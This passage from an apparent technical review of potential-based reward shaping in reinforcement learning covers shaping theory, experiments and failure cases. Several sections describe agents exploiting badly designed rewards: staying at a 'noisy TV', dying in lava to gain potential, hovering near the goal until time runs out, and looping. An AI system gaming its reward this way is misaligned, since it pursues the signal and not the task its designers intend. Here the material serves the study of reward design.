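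Using the number of moves actually needed would fix the problem, but that number has to be calculated. *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban* (2021) uses a search algorithm to do this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A potential based on the distance the search calculated sped up learning on sets of puzzles with two and three boxes.

This is again nearly circular, because the search has to solve a puzzle before the agent can learn from it. But the agent learns a single policy for many puzzles, and that policy might eventually solve new ones quickly. The agent cannot learn from harder puzzles this way, because the search cannot solve them in a reasonable time.

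### Solving a simpler version of the task

A designer can avoid much of this work by solving a coarser version of the task. For the maze, it would be enough to know which passages connect. The blocked passage leads only back to the start, so the designer could give it a lower potential than the start without counting cells.

Canonaco and colleagues did this for a grid with eight rooms, using a simplified version that contained only the rooms and the connections between them. They calculated the optimal value of each room and used it as the potential of every cell in that room. The agent therefore gets guidance when it goes through a door, much as the agent in the flag grid did when it picked up a flag. A Q-learning agent with this potential did better than an earlier method that used the same kind of abstraction but had to train two learners at once.

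They also applied abstractions to three Atari games, where the extra rewards let a simple neural network match the performance of convolutional networks, which are designed for images. A person still had to decide what the simplified game should contain. In *Automating Abstraction For Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Burden (2020) tried to remove this step by having agents build their own abstractions from experience.

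The correct solution to a simplified task does not always make a good potential. *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis* (Grześ, 2010) compares several potentials in a 13 × 18 maze of rooms and halls with six flags. The agent could collect the flags in any order and received 100 points for each one it brought to the goal. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, however many flags it had.

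This made it easy to settle for too little. In ten runs without shaping, the agent never learned to collect more than one flag. Each time it picked up the one closest to the goal and finished. Grześ tried the following potentials:

- The flag count gave the agent the same increase for every flag.
- The plan potential came from a planning program, which worked out a sequence of 17 actions such as entering a room or taking a flag. The potential rose with each stage of the plan that the agent completed.
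- The abstract-value potential came from a simplified task with 448 states, one for each combination of room or hall and collected flags. Grześ solved this task and used its values.

He also tested the sum of the flag count and the plan potential. Only the plan potential and this sum ever led the agent to collect all six flags, and they did not do so in every run.

The abstract values did notably worse, although they contained the same correct knowledge as the plan and are closer to an approximation of V. Grześ suspected that they offered too many good routes, because they rose toward the goal from everywhere, whereas the plan potential rose along a single route. In one run he examined, the agent with the abstract values visited 202 of the 448 abstract states, compared with 106 for the agent with the plan. While the agent with the abstract values was exploring several long routes, it settled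 on a short route with few flags, because the reward from that route needed less time to spread back to the start. This evidence comes from one maze, but it suggests that a potential close to V is not necessarily the best for an agent that commits early to whatever works.

The flag count misled the agent differently, by encouraging it to take the nearest flag next, although the shortest complete route may leave a nearby flag until later. Grześ compares this to planning a tour of several towns by always driving to the nearest one. In a second set of experiments, he gave a reward of −1 for each step and started the agent with very high estimates for every action, which made it explore much more widely. All of the potentials then greatly sped up learning. After 100,000 episodes, however, the agent with the flag count still had a worse policy than the agent without shaping, which had slowly caught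 up with the best agents.

Grześ also put mistakes into the plan, again using the agents that explored less. When the planner's information left out a door, the agent found the shortcut anyway and did better than the plan. When it included a door that did not exist, the agent still collected all six flags in seven cases out of ten. But when he left a flag out of the planner's instructions, no agent recovered. Agents also struggled with a plan that listed all the flags in a poor order.

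A designer can also learn the potential from other tasks. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) trained a potential on a collection of related tasks and reused it on new ones, including unfamiliar grid maps, where agents learned faster and more reliably with it than without it. This works only if the designer has enough similar tasks. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) suggests staying with the original task and using as the potential a second value function that the agent can learn faster than its main one.

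### Learning from demonstrations

If someone can already do the task, the designer can use a recording of them to estimate which states are promising. The simplest way is to number the states in the order the demonstrator visited them and use the numbers as potentials, as Grześ did with the stages of a plan. But demonstrators make mistakes, and they never visit most of the states.

*D-Shape* (2022) tested how much the mistakes matter. With the help of demonstrations, its agents learned to reach a goal in grids of three sizes. The best demonstrations followed two edges of the grid to the goal. The others ended up to six steps from the goal in the smaller grids and up to 12 in the largest. Over 30 training runs, the agents consistently learned the optimal behavior whichever demonstrations they had, and needed less experience than agents with a potential based on Manhattan distance. However,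 most of these demonstrations went in roughly the right direction, so this is a mild test compared with the blocked passage.

Demonstrations don't have to include the demonstrator's actions. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) learned a value function from observations alone, such as frames of video. An agent that tries to maximize the learned value directly may get stuck wherever the value is wrong, so the paper also used it as a potential.

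### Using the agent's own estimates

Q-learning agents estimate V anyway, and the estimate improves during training. Adamczyk and colleagues used it as the potential, multiplied by a constant, η. This method, which they call bootstrapped reward shaping, needs no knowledge of the task and only one changed line of code. With r as the task reward, the usual Q-learning target of r + γV(s′) becomes

r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − ηV(s)

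The method can't help an agent find its first reward. In the corridor, all estimates are zero until the agent reaches cell 4, so the potentials are zero too. Once cell 3 has a value, the next move from cell 2 to cell 3 brings a larger adjustment than usual. For a simple learning algorithm, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from faster adjustment, which a designer could also get by raising the learning rate.

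They tested the method on 40 Atari games, with five runs of 10 million steps for each setting. The median score across the games rose from 45% to 60% of the human level. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but they fell in six.

The counts for individual games are probably too favorable, because Adamczyk and colleagues tried six values of η in each game and reported the best. The experiments also went well beyond the theory. A potential that changes during learning needs its own proof, and theirs covers only values stored in a table, with η below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or about 0.005 when γ = 0.99. The smallest positive η they tried on Atari was 0.5, and the best overall was about 2. If learning converges, the potential becomes ηV/(1 + η), which is two-thirds of V when η = 2.

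### Potentials from language models

Large language models contain a lot of knowledge about everyday tasks, including what it looks like when someone is about to open a drawer. In the past two years, researchers have begun to use this knowledge to choose potentials. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes a first approach from 2025 that used a language model's knowledge of the task. For each new environment, people had to write a translation of the agent's states and actions into text.

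Müller and Kudenko avoided the translation by using vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The designer provides only a short description of the goal, and the method then works as follows:

1. The agent explores without guidance and saves images of what happens.
2. The vision-language model receives pairs of these images and says which one is closer to the goal.
3. A smaller network learns to give each image a score that fits these answers. The larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the better image should be to win the comparison.
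4. The score, squeezed into a range from 0 to 0.9, becomes the potential. The agent continues to train, and the process repeats with new images.

Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 in these tasks. The limit of 0.9 follows advice in their earlier paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and ensures that the agent still gains at least 0.1 when it enters the goal and loses its potential. Without such a limit, the agent could receive a negative reward the first time it reaches the goal, as in the corridor when the goal was worth 2 and the last move earned −1.

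They tested the method on seven tasks for simulated robot arms, with five training runs per task. They also checked how often the model chose the right image. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct answers | Learning compared with the task reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Stove burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
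| Button | 59.4% | Faster, and better than with a detailed reward designed by people |
| Window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Door | 48.5% | Slightly faster |
| Drawer | 47.7% | Slightly faster |

The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and their judgments were not very accurate. The model used for the button, window, door and drawer tasks picked the second image at least 80% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Accuracy doesn't explain all of the differences between tasks. The kitchen tasks at the top of the table were harder to explore, and the agents learned them more slowly and less reliably than the button and window tasks.

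For comparison, Müller and Kudenko trained other agents with a method that adds the learned score directly to the task reward. This method makes the mistake of rewarding the agent for being in a good state, and it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks. With the same kind of unreliable judge, the potential-based agents never did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

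In a separate experiment on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a judge whose accuracy they could set. The agents learned noticeably faster when at least 60% of the judge's answers were correct. When every answer was wrong, the potential encouraged the agents to avoid the goal, and they did worse at first than agents without shaping. They still learned the task eventually and overtook the unshaped agents. The researchers suggest that any extra reward may have made the agents explore more, even in the wrong direction.

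*World Potential Model* (2026) similarly treats pretrained knowledge of the world as a source of potentials that measure progress. *Length Value Model* (2026) applies the idea to training language models themselves, where a state is the text written so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). It proposes using a learned model of output length as the potential. If this potential stays fixed while the language model trains, it would only spread information about the final reward over the individual tokens, whereas rewarding short answers directly would change the task.

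## Why does shaping speed up learning, and when does it not?

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from the return of every policy, but the resulting guarantee covers only the agent's final policy, not how quickly the agent learns it. A good potential speeds up learning because the agent has to choose its first actions before it knows anything about the task, and the shaping rewards give it a reason to repeat the right ones. But a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out.

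### The same updates from a different starting point

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that if a Q-learning agent keeps its estimates in a table, shaping has the same effect on learning as raising its initial estimates. He compared an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives only the task reward but starts with estimates for each state s that are higher by Φ(s). He proved that if both agents have the same experiences, they change their estimates by the same amount at every step.

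Suppose cells 0 to 3 of the corridor again have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and both agents move right from cell 2 for the first time. Each agent calculates its error by adding the reward to the discounted value of its highest estimate in the next cell, then subtracting its old estimate for the move. With a learning rate of 0.5, it changes the old estimate by half the error.

| | With shaping, estimates start at 0 | Without shaping, estimates start at Φ |
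|---|---|---|
| Old estimate for moving right | 0 | 2 |
| Reward | 0.97 | 0 |
| Discounted best estimate in cell 3 | 0 | 2.97 |
| Error | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| New estimate for moving right | 0.485 | 2.485 |
| Estimate for moving left | 0 | 2 |

Both agents now prefer moving right by 0.485. To see that this always works, write the second agent's estimates as Q + Φ. Its error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

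Grouping the potentials with the reward gives r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the error of the agent with shaping. The two sets of estimates initially differ by Φ, and they continue to differ by Φ because both change by the same amount.

The agents also choose their actions with the same probabilities if their exploration rule depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. They include always taking the action with the highest estimate, usually taking it but occasionally acting at random (ε-greedy exploration), and making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimate (Boltzmann exploration). A rule that made the probabilities proportional to the estimates themselves would not be advantage-based. After the update in the table, it would make the first agent always move right from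 cell 2, and the second only 55% of the time.

The result extends to Sarsa and to eligibility traces. Wiewiora advises designers who use a table to set the initial estimates to Φ and leave the rewards unchanged.

For these agents, shaping therefore provides only a head start, but it can be a large one. Suppose the agent with shaping always takes the move with the higher estimate and breaks ties with a coin toss. A move to the right raises its estimate above zero, and a move to the left from cells 1 to 3 lowers its estimate below zero, so the agent makes at most one wrong move in each of these cells before its first success. It first reaches the goal after 8 moves on average, compared with 20 without shaping.

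### What changes with a neural network

A designer can write any starting value into a table, but a neural network calculates all its estimates from shared weights, so the designer can't simply set the entry for cell 2 to 2. The algebra still works if the designer adds Φ to the network's output as a fixed term, because the errors then match as before. But an update in one state also shifts the estimates for others. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that estimates for states the agent has never visited may have drifted from their initial values by the time it reaches them.

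Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of choosing actions by comparing Q-values. In the common actor-critic form, a second network, the critic, predicts the return, and the agent makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic predicts V − Φ under the shaped reward, its errors are the same as those of a critic that predicts V under the task reward. Shaping then makes no difference to the policy's updates, so it matters only while the critic is still learning.

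Even this version holds exactly only if terminal states have a potential of 0, the algorithm handles time limits correctly and nothing rescales the rewards. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained their agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method, using software that automatically rescales rewards. Their critic also had to learn V − Φ from the agent's limited view, which didn't include the position that Φ depended on.

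### How far ahead the agent has to look

Wiewiora identified the head start but did not measure how much time it saves. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, studied learning speed using the "reward horizon", the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. If the reward horizon is H, an agent can identify the best first action by considering only the next H steps. The gap between the best plan and the second best must also be large enough, relative to the randomness in their returns, for the agent to detect it in a reasonable number of attempts.

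In the corridor, an agent in cell 0 has to look four moves ahead to see any task reward. With the potentials, it only has to look one move ahead, because moving right always earns more immediate reward than moving left.

Potentials can do this because they cancel completely only over a whole episode. If a plan stops earlier, its return still includes the potential of the state where it ends, which takes the place of the rewards after that point.

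Laud and DeJong designed an algorithm that uses the reward horizon, H. In each new state, it tries every plan of length H enough times to identify the best one, commits to that plan's first action for that state, and moves on. With two actions and no randomness, there are 2ᴴ plans. For a goal 20 cells away, shaping reduces H from 20 to 1, which cuts the number of plans from about a million to two.

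They proved that the number of episodes this algorithm needs grows exponentially with the reward horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. It depends instead on the "critical region", which consists of the states that a good policy is likely to visit. In a large maze, this might be a single route. (The bound also rises if some state in the critical region is hard to reach.)

Unlike ordinary algorithms, this one has to know the reward horizon in advance, so Laud and DeJong also tested Q-learning on their simulated walking machine, which took about 30 actions per episode. They used the best shaping function from their earlier work but delivered its rewards at different intervals. The table shows how many episodes the machine needed before it walked 11 meters on average.

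| Shaping reward | Episodes |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Agents that received feedback sooner learned faster. But at the end of each interval, the agent received the average of the shaping rewards, not their sum, so agents with longer intervals also received less reward in total. Some of the difference in learning speed may therefore come from the amount of reward rather than the delay.

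Delay alone is not always a problem. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) considers a task in which each correct action is worth 1 but the agent receives the total only at the end, so the reward horizon is the length of the episode. If the agent plays randomly after its first action, it scores 1 more on average when that action is correct than when it is wrong. It can therefore find the right first action by comparing average scores.

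Their "effective horizon" accounts for this by combining the number of steps for which an agent must try every sequence of actions with the number of random continuations it needs to compare them. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct action earns one, the effective horizon barely depends on the episode's length, even when the rewards come late. In 104 of 155 standard test environments without randomness, the action with the best average score under random play was also optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 and in only 15 of the other 51.

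Laidlaw and colleagues then made 77 shaped versions of 33 grid worlds and checked whether the effective horizon predicted how much shaping would change the experience needed to learn. Its predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN (deep Q-network), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. An older measure did worse for PPO, at 0.20, but better for DQN, at 0.70.

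They conclude that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping, which seems generous. For PPO, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4. Three other measures don't depend on the reward and so predicted no change, yet they were typically off by a factor of only 1.3. Shaping therefore typically changed the amount of experience PPO needed by only about that factor.

### Which states the agent can ignore

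An agent can also save time by never exploring most of the environment. Practitioners usually prefer shaping the reward to using the systematic exploration methods that theorists have designed. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because even the best general method may have to visit every state at least once, while a designer's hint can rule out whole regions.

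The proof uses a modified version of UCBVI, a systematic exploration algorithm that adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The designer supplies a rough value for each state, and the true value is at most β times that. The algorithm uses the rough values to scale the exploration bonuses, and it never lets its estimate of a state's value exceed β times the rough value. If the designer rates a state at 3 and β is 2, the state can't be worth more than 6, so an agent that can get 9 elsewhere soon stops going there. It also stops visiting any states it can reach only through that one.

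The main term in their bound on the agent's total losses depends on how many states remain after this pruning. The pruning itself adds losses that grow only with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

In simulations, the method helped most in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and one half led nowhere useful. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but performance got worse when β was very large.

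These results don't directly cover potential-based shaping, because the algorithm never adds the designer's values to the reward. An ordinary Q-learning agent has no upper limits on its estimates and no systematic way to rule out half a corridor.

### Why adding a constant to the potential matters

Adding the same constant to the potential of every nonterminal state can determine whether the agent learns anything, even though it changes neither the optimal policy nor which states the designer considers better.

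In the corridor, using minus the distance to the goal instead of the cell number lowers the potentials of cells 0 to 3 by 4. If the agent in cell 0 bumps into the wall, it now earns 0.99 × (−4) + 4 = 0.04. An agent that starts with estimates of zero and always takes the best-looking action has a 50% chance of trying this first. If it does, bumping into the wall looks better than the untried move to the right, so the agent keeps doing it forever. If it sometimes moved at random, it would escape, but only after wasting time.

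Wiewiora's equivalence implies that this agent behaves as if its estimates in cell 0 started at −4, far below the true values of 9.61 and 9.70. Almost any action it tries returns more than its estimate, so the agent repeats whatever it tried first. Wiewiora warned that when initial estimates are too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When initial estimates are high, every action returns less than its estimate, so the agent moves on to others, and in environments without randomness the search time grows only polynomially.

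Müller and Kudenko turned this into a rule for choosing the constant. Suppose all estimates start at Q₀. The first update raises an estimate if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it if the reward is smaller. Shaping guides the agent well when moves to a higher potential raise the estimate, moves to a lower potential lower it, and standing still does not raise it.

If an ordinary step has a task reward of r, they shift every shaped reward by

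b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

except on moves into a terminal state. The designer does this by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of each nonterminal state. In the corridor, Q₀ and r are both zero, so potentials of 0 to 3 need no shift. Whatever Q₀ was, the agent now learns like an unshaped agent whose estimates start at Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ), where the last term is the value of receiving r forever.

Multiplying the potential by a constant doesn't have the same effect. Reaching the goal should raise the estimate and ending the episode anywhere else should lower it, so the potentials have an upper and a lower limit. If Q₀ and r are zero and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the potentials must lie between 0 and 1. If every step gives a reward of −1, including the last, no potential meets both conditions.

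Even with an ideal potential, how much shaping helps depends on the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid. Agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 did not learn the task within 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, because optimal actions also have a value of 0 under this potential and so looked no better than untried ones. Starting the estimates slightly below 0 solved this problem.

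### When an improvement is too small to reward

No constant added to the potentials fixes every case. When potentials are positive, the shaping term penalizes the agent for any increase in potential smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. For example, in a corridor of 200 cells with the cell numbers as potentials and γ = 0.99, moving from cell 150 to cell 151 earns 0.99 × 151 − 150 = −0.51. If the potential is instead minus the distance to the goal, an agent 150 cells away gains 0.51 for stepping back. Scaling up the potentials doesn't help, because the threshold grows in proportion.

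If a potential varies continuously, as a robot's distance to its target does, the agent can make arbitrarily small improvements, and some of them will always earn a negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by scaling the potential to run from 0 to 1 and using it as an exponent. With a base of 32 and γ = 0.99, any improvement in the scaled potential larger than about 0.003 earns a positive reward, whatever state the agent is in. Each step forward in the 200-cell corridor is an improvement of 0.005, so every one would now earn a positive reward.

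Müller and Kudenko used potentials of this kind to test their rule for the constant. In a grid world, they based the potential on the Manhattan distance, a perfect guide because there were no walls. Ordinary steps earned 0 and the goal earned 1. For each initial estimate they tried (−1, 0 and 1), only the agents with the matching constant learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The others made no progress, even with a perfect guide.

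When each step gave a reward of −1 instead, the matching constant again worked best, but less reliably. Runs either succeeded very quickly or not at all. With γ = 0.95 and estimates that start at zero, the rule lowers every potential by 20, so the agent receives about 20 extra reward when the episode ends, wherever it ends. Müller and Kudenko also gave a potential of zero to the state where an episode ran out of time, and some agents kept returning to such a state.

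They then tried DQN on two standard control tasks, with ten training runs for each setting. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright, so the rule calls for a negative b. Agents with a b of zero or less learned faster than unshaped agents, while those with a positive b hardly learned. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and each step costs 1. Only agents with b = 0 or b = 1 learned to do this reliably, and b = 1, which the rule recommends, worked best. These results support the rule's direction more than its exact value, since several settings worked in Cart Pole and nobody knows a network's initial estimates as precisely as a table's.

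### Good potentials that did not help

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that shaping often wastes the designer's knowledge. With an ideal potential, an algorithm could choose the best actions from immediate rewards alone. But if its discount factor is, say, 0.99, it still estimates how each action affects rewards hundreds of steps later.

One solution is to shorten the agent's horizon as well. This means choosing a number λ between 0 and 1, reducing the discount factor to λγ, and adding (1 − λ)γΦ(s′) to the task reward. When λ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward and the potential of the next state. This can change the optimal policy if the potential is wrong, so λ is raised towards 1 during training.

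They tested this on simulated robots with SAC (soft actor-critic), using 30 runs per setting. Their method generally learned faster, while ordinary potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping. They attribute this partly to the long horizon and partly to the changed size of the rewards, to which SAC is very sensitive. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged shaping because they had tuned SAC's settings for the original reward.

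Shaping may not help a neural network much, even when the potential is the exact optimal value function. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with PPO in a trading game that has a known mathematical solution. Shaping improved the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and shaping did better in only three of five pairs of runs. The rewards for individual steps also varied about 75% more with shaping. In *RECREG* (2026), which concerns agents that must obey safety rules, a potential based on the number of stages left in a task made learning less stable. With one algorithm, the agent learned the safest possible behavior and earned no reward.

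In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid worlds, the effect of shaping depended heavily on the task. They tested the straight-line potential and one based on the shortest path around the obstacles. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, with ten runs per entry. The agent saw either a 7 × 7 or a 5 × 5 area.

| Barrier and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
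|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped with the lava, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they could not find the gap. With the wall, unshaped agents already found the gap almost every time, so shaping could not help much.

Both potentials were negative, so an agent that stepped into the lava gained reward because its potential rose to zero. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave about 0.5 for dying and at most 0.12 for a step forward. With the larger view, agents using this potential died in 53% of episodes early in training, compared with 29% for the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. Dying never became the best policy, because an agent that reaches the goal collects the same total from shaping,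 plus the task reward.

The average for the wall is low, at 0.65, largely because in three of the ten runs the agent went in loops and never learned. Negative potentials also give a small reward for standing still, and in these runs an agent that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty, but the agent still never learned in two of ten new runs. They suspect that the critic could not learn V − Φ from such a small view, or that the automatic rescaling of rewards interfered, but they tested neither explanation.

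## When does the guarantee fail, or fail to help?

Shaping slowed some agents in the grid worlds, but reaching the goal was still the best policy. If one of the theorem's assumptions fails, the best policy itself can change. This happens most easily at the end of an episode.

### Exits with a potential

Suppose an agent is one step away from two exits. Exit A gives a reward of 5 and has a potential of 0, while exit B gives a reward of 3 and has a potential of 4. Shaping subtracts the potential of the agent's current state whichever exit it takes, so we can leave that potential out of the comparison.

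| Exit | Task reward | Discounted potential of the exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 5.00 |
| B | 3 | 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 | 6.96 |

The agent takes exit B, although exit A is better for the task. It never leaves an exit, so it keeps B's potential of 4, which it would lose on leaving if B were an ordinary state.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a more extreme example. One exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ attributes this to the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which is left over when the sum telescopes after N steps and depends on the agent's actions because they affect which state s_N is. Setting the potential of every terminal state to 0 fixes the problem, as in the corridor.

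According to Grześ, the 1999 paper did not settle this. For undiscounted tasks, Ng and colleagues required the shaping reward to be zero in goal states, but that concerns moves out of the goal, and the problem comes from the move into it. In his 2010 thesis, Grześ had suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but this only shifts the problem back one step. Suppose a hallway leads to each exit, and the hallway before exit B now has the potential of 4. From the fork, going to A is worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Going to B is worth 0.99 × 4 for entering the hallway plus 0.99 × 3 for the exit, or 6.93.

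Shaping can also change the optimal policy in a task with only one exit. If cell 4 of the corridor had a potential of −20, entering it would be worth 10 − 19.8 = −9.8 before subtracting the potential of cell 3, so the agent would do better to wander forever. Grześ shows that without discounting, all exits may share the same nonzero potential, provided every episode reaches one of them.

The rule prevents a designer from using the potential to mark some endings as bad, so a penalty for dying has to go in the task reward. In their lava grid, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried lowering the straight-line potential by about 0.12 in the cells next to the lava, but 56% of episodes during early training ended in the lava, compared with 53% without the change. An agent that steps into the lava gets back whatever the designer subtracted from the cell beside it. The change may also have discouraged the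 agent from using the only gap in the barrier, which was in line with the lava.

### Episodes that run out of time

Designers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. Grześ points out that the agent's last state is then terminal for that episode, so its potential is left over too.

For example, suppose the goal in the corridor is worth only 2, cells 0 to 3 have potentials of 0 to 3, and the episode stops after 11 moves. An agent that walks to the goal gets 1.94. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 3 and 2 is in cell 3 when time runs out, so it keeps 0.99¹¹ × 3 = 2.69. With a limit of 101 moves, it would keep only 1.09, so a longer limit reduces the problem.

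Grześ fixes this by setting the potential of each episode's last state to 0, even if that state keeps its usual potential in other episodes. The agent that hovers next to the goal then loses its 3 points at the end and gets nothing overall.

This is right if the time limit is part of the task, as in a soccer match. The state then has to include the time remaining, since the best move may depend on it. Often, though, the limit only keeps training manageable, and the task would otherwise continue. A learning algorithm can account for this by bootstrapping, which means adding its own estimate of the rewards the agent would have received after the cutoff. Under the shaped reward, the value of continuing from the last state is V − Φ, and the −Φ cancels the potential the agent has just received. In this case the last state should keep its usual potential, as it did in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's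 experiments.

Some algorithms need a nonzero final potential. A planning program that searches a few moves ahead can use the potential of the last state it reaches in place of the rewards beyond it. Setting that potential to 0 would remove this guidance. Grześ cites a proof by Eck and colleagues that such planning preserves the best policy only in the limit, as the search gets longer.

R-max, a systematic exploration algorithm, has a similar feature. Until it has tried an action often enough, it assumes that the action leads to an imaginary state with the highest possible value, so its plans end when they reach such an action. Grześ found that only the potentials of unknown states affect where the algorithm explores, and that they need only be zero or higher to keep it optimistic. In 2008, Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov had required potentials at least as high as the true values, a requirement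 that Grześ traces to an error in their formula.

### Potentials that change during training

The original proof assumes that a state's potential never changes. Many designers want to revise it as they learn more about the task, and so do automated methods such as the one by Müller and Kudenko, which keeps retraining its potential on new images. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to these cases. The shaping reward becomes

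F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in state s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. When the agent leaves a state, it has to repay the potential that the state had on its arrival, not the current one.

For example, suppose cell 3 has a potential of 3 when the agent enters, and the potential drops to 1 during the visit because the cell is no longer new. If the formula subtracts only 1 when the agent leaves, the agent gains nearly 2 points just by visiting the cell. If the potential recovers while the agent is away, the agent can repeat this. The correct formula subtracts 3, so the terms cancel as before.

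The potentials also have to stay within fixed limits. With a discount factor of 0.99, if they grew by slightly more than 1% per step, the leftover potential at the end of a long run would never shrink to zero.

Devlin and Kudenko also proved that a changing potential no longer has the same effect as setting the initial estimates, because an agent can't start with estimates based on a potential that hasn't been computed yet.

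Bahrpeyma distinguishes revising a potential from using a fixed potential that depends on more information. The flag potential from the 1999 experiments is of the second kind, so the original theorem already covered it. He also warns that the potential may change between the move and the update, because many modern algorithms store old experiences and learn from them repeatedly. The algorithm can keep the terms consistent by recalculating both from the current potential each time it reuses an experience.

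The result does not cover arbitrary bonuses that change over time. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which route is best. The agent can't collect the bonus repeatedly by going in a loop, but it may still gain more reward by taking a detour to collect it once.

### Curiosity bonuses

Curiosity bonuses, which researchers call intrinsic motivation, are a common kind of changing reward. The designer may not know which states are promising, so the agent gets a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places or for observations it failed to predict. In a well-known failure called the "noisy TV", an agent rewarded for surprise finds a screen showing random images and stays there because it can never learn to predict the next image.

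These bonuses depend on what the agent has done before, so they do not fit the original theorem. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, worked out a condition under which a potential may depend on anything at all. From time t until the end of an episode at time N, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

The best policy stays the same if the agent's action at time t can't change the expected value of this expression. A potential that depends only on the state and is 0 at the end meets this boundary condition. The condition can also hold when both terms depend on the action, as long as the effects cancel.

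They use this to make almost any curiosity bonus safe. The agent receives the bonus as usual on every step but the last, when it receives a penalty equal to the sum of the earlier bonuses, each divided by the discount factor once for every step since the agent received it. If an episode has four steps, the discount factor is 0.99, and the bonuses on the first three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the penalty on the fourth is 1/0.99³ + 0.5/0.99² + 0.333/0.99 = 1.88. The bonuses and the penalty then sum to zero when discounted to the start of the episode. This works for any bonus that does not depend on the agent's future actions.

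An agent that understood this from the start would ignore the bonus. Forbes and colleagues rely on the long delay before the penalty that cancels the bonuses, which makes it hard for the agent to discover that they are worthless, so it explores in the meantime. However, the agent may also learn that places it reaches late in an episode are bad, because it receives the large penalty there, and the goal is often one of those places. They therefore tested a second version that subtracts the average bonus from each step, so the final adjustment averages about zero.

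In the main experiment, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid within 640 steps. It received a bonus of α the first time it visited a square in an episode, α/2 the second time, and so on. The table shows how many million steps the agent needed to settle on a policy, followed by its average episode length afterwards.

| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
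|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 (35.9 steps) | Did not settle | Did not settle |
| Ordinary | 1.46 (37.3 steps) | 2.88 (60.5 steps) | 6.07 (62.0 steps) |
| Repaid at the end | 2.29 (37.1 steps) | Did not settle | Did not settle |
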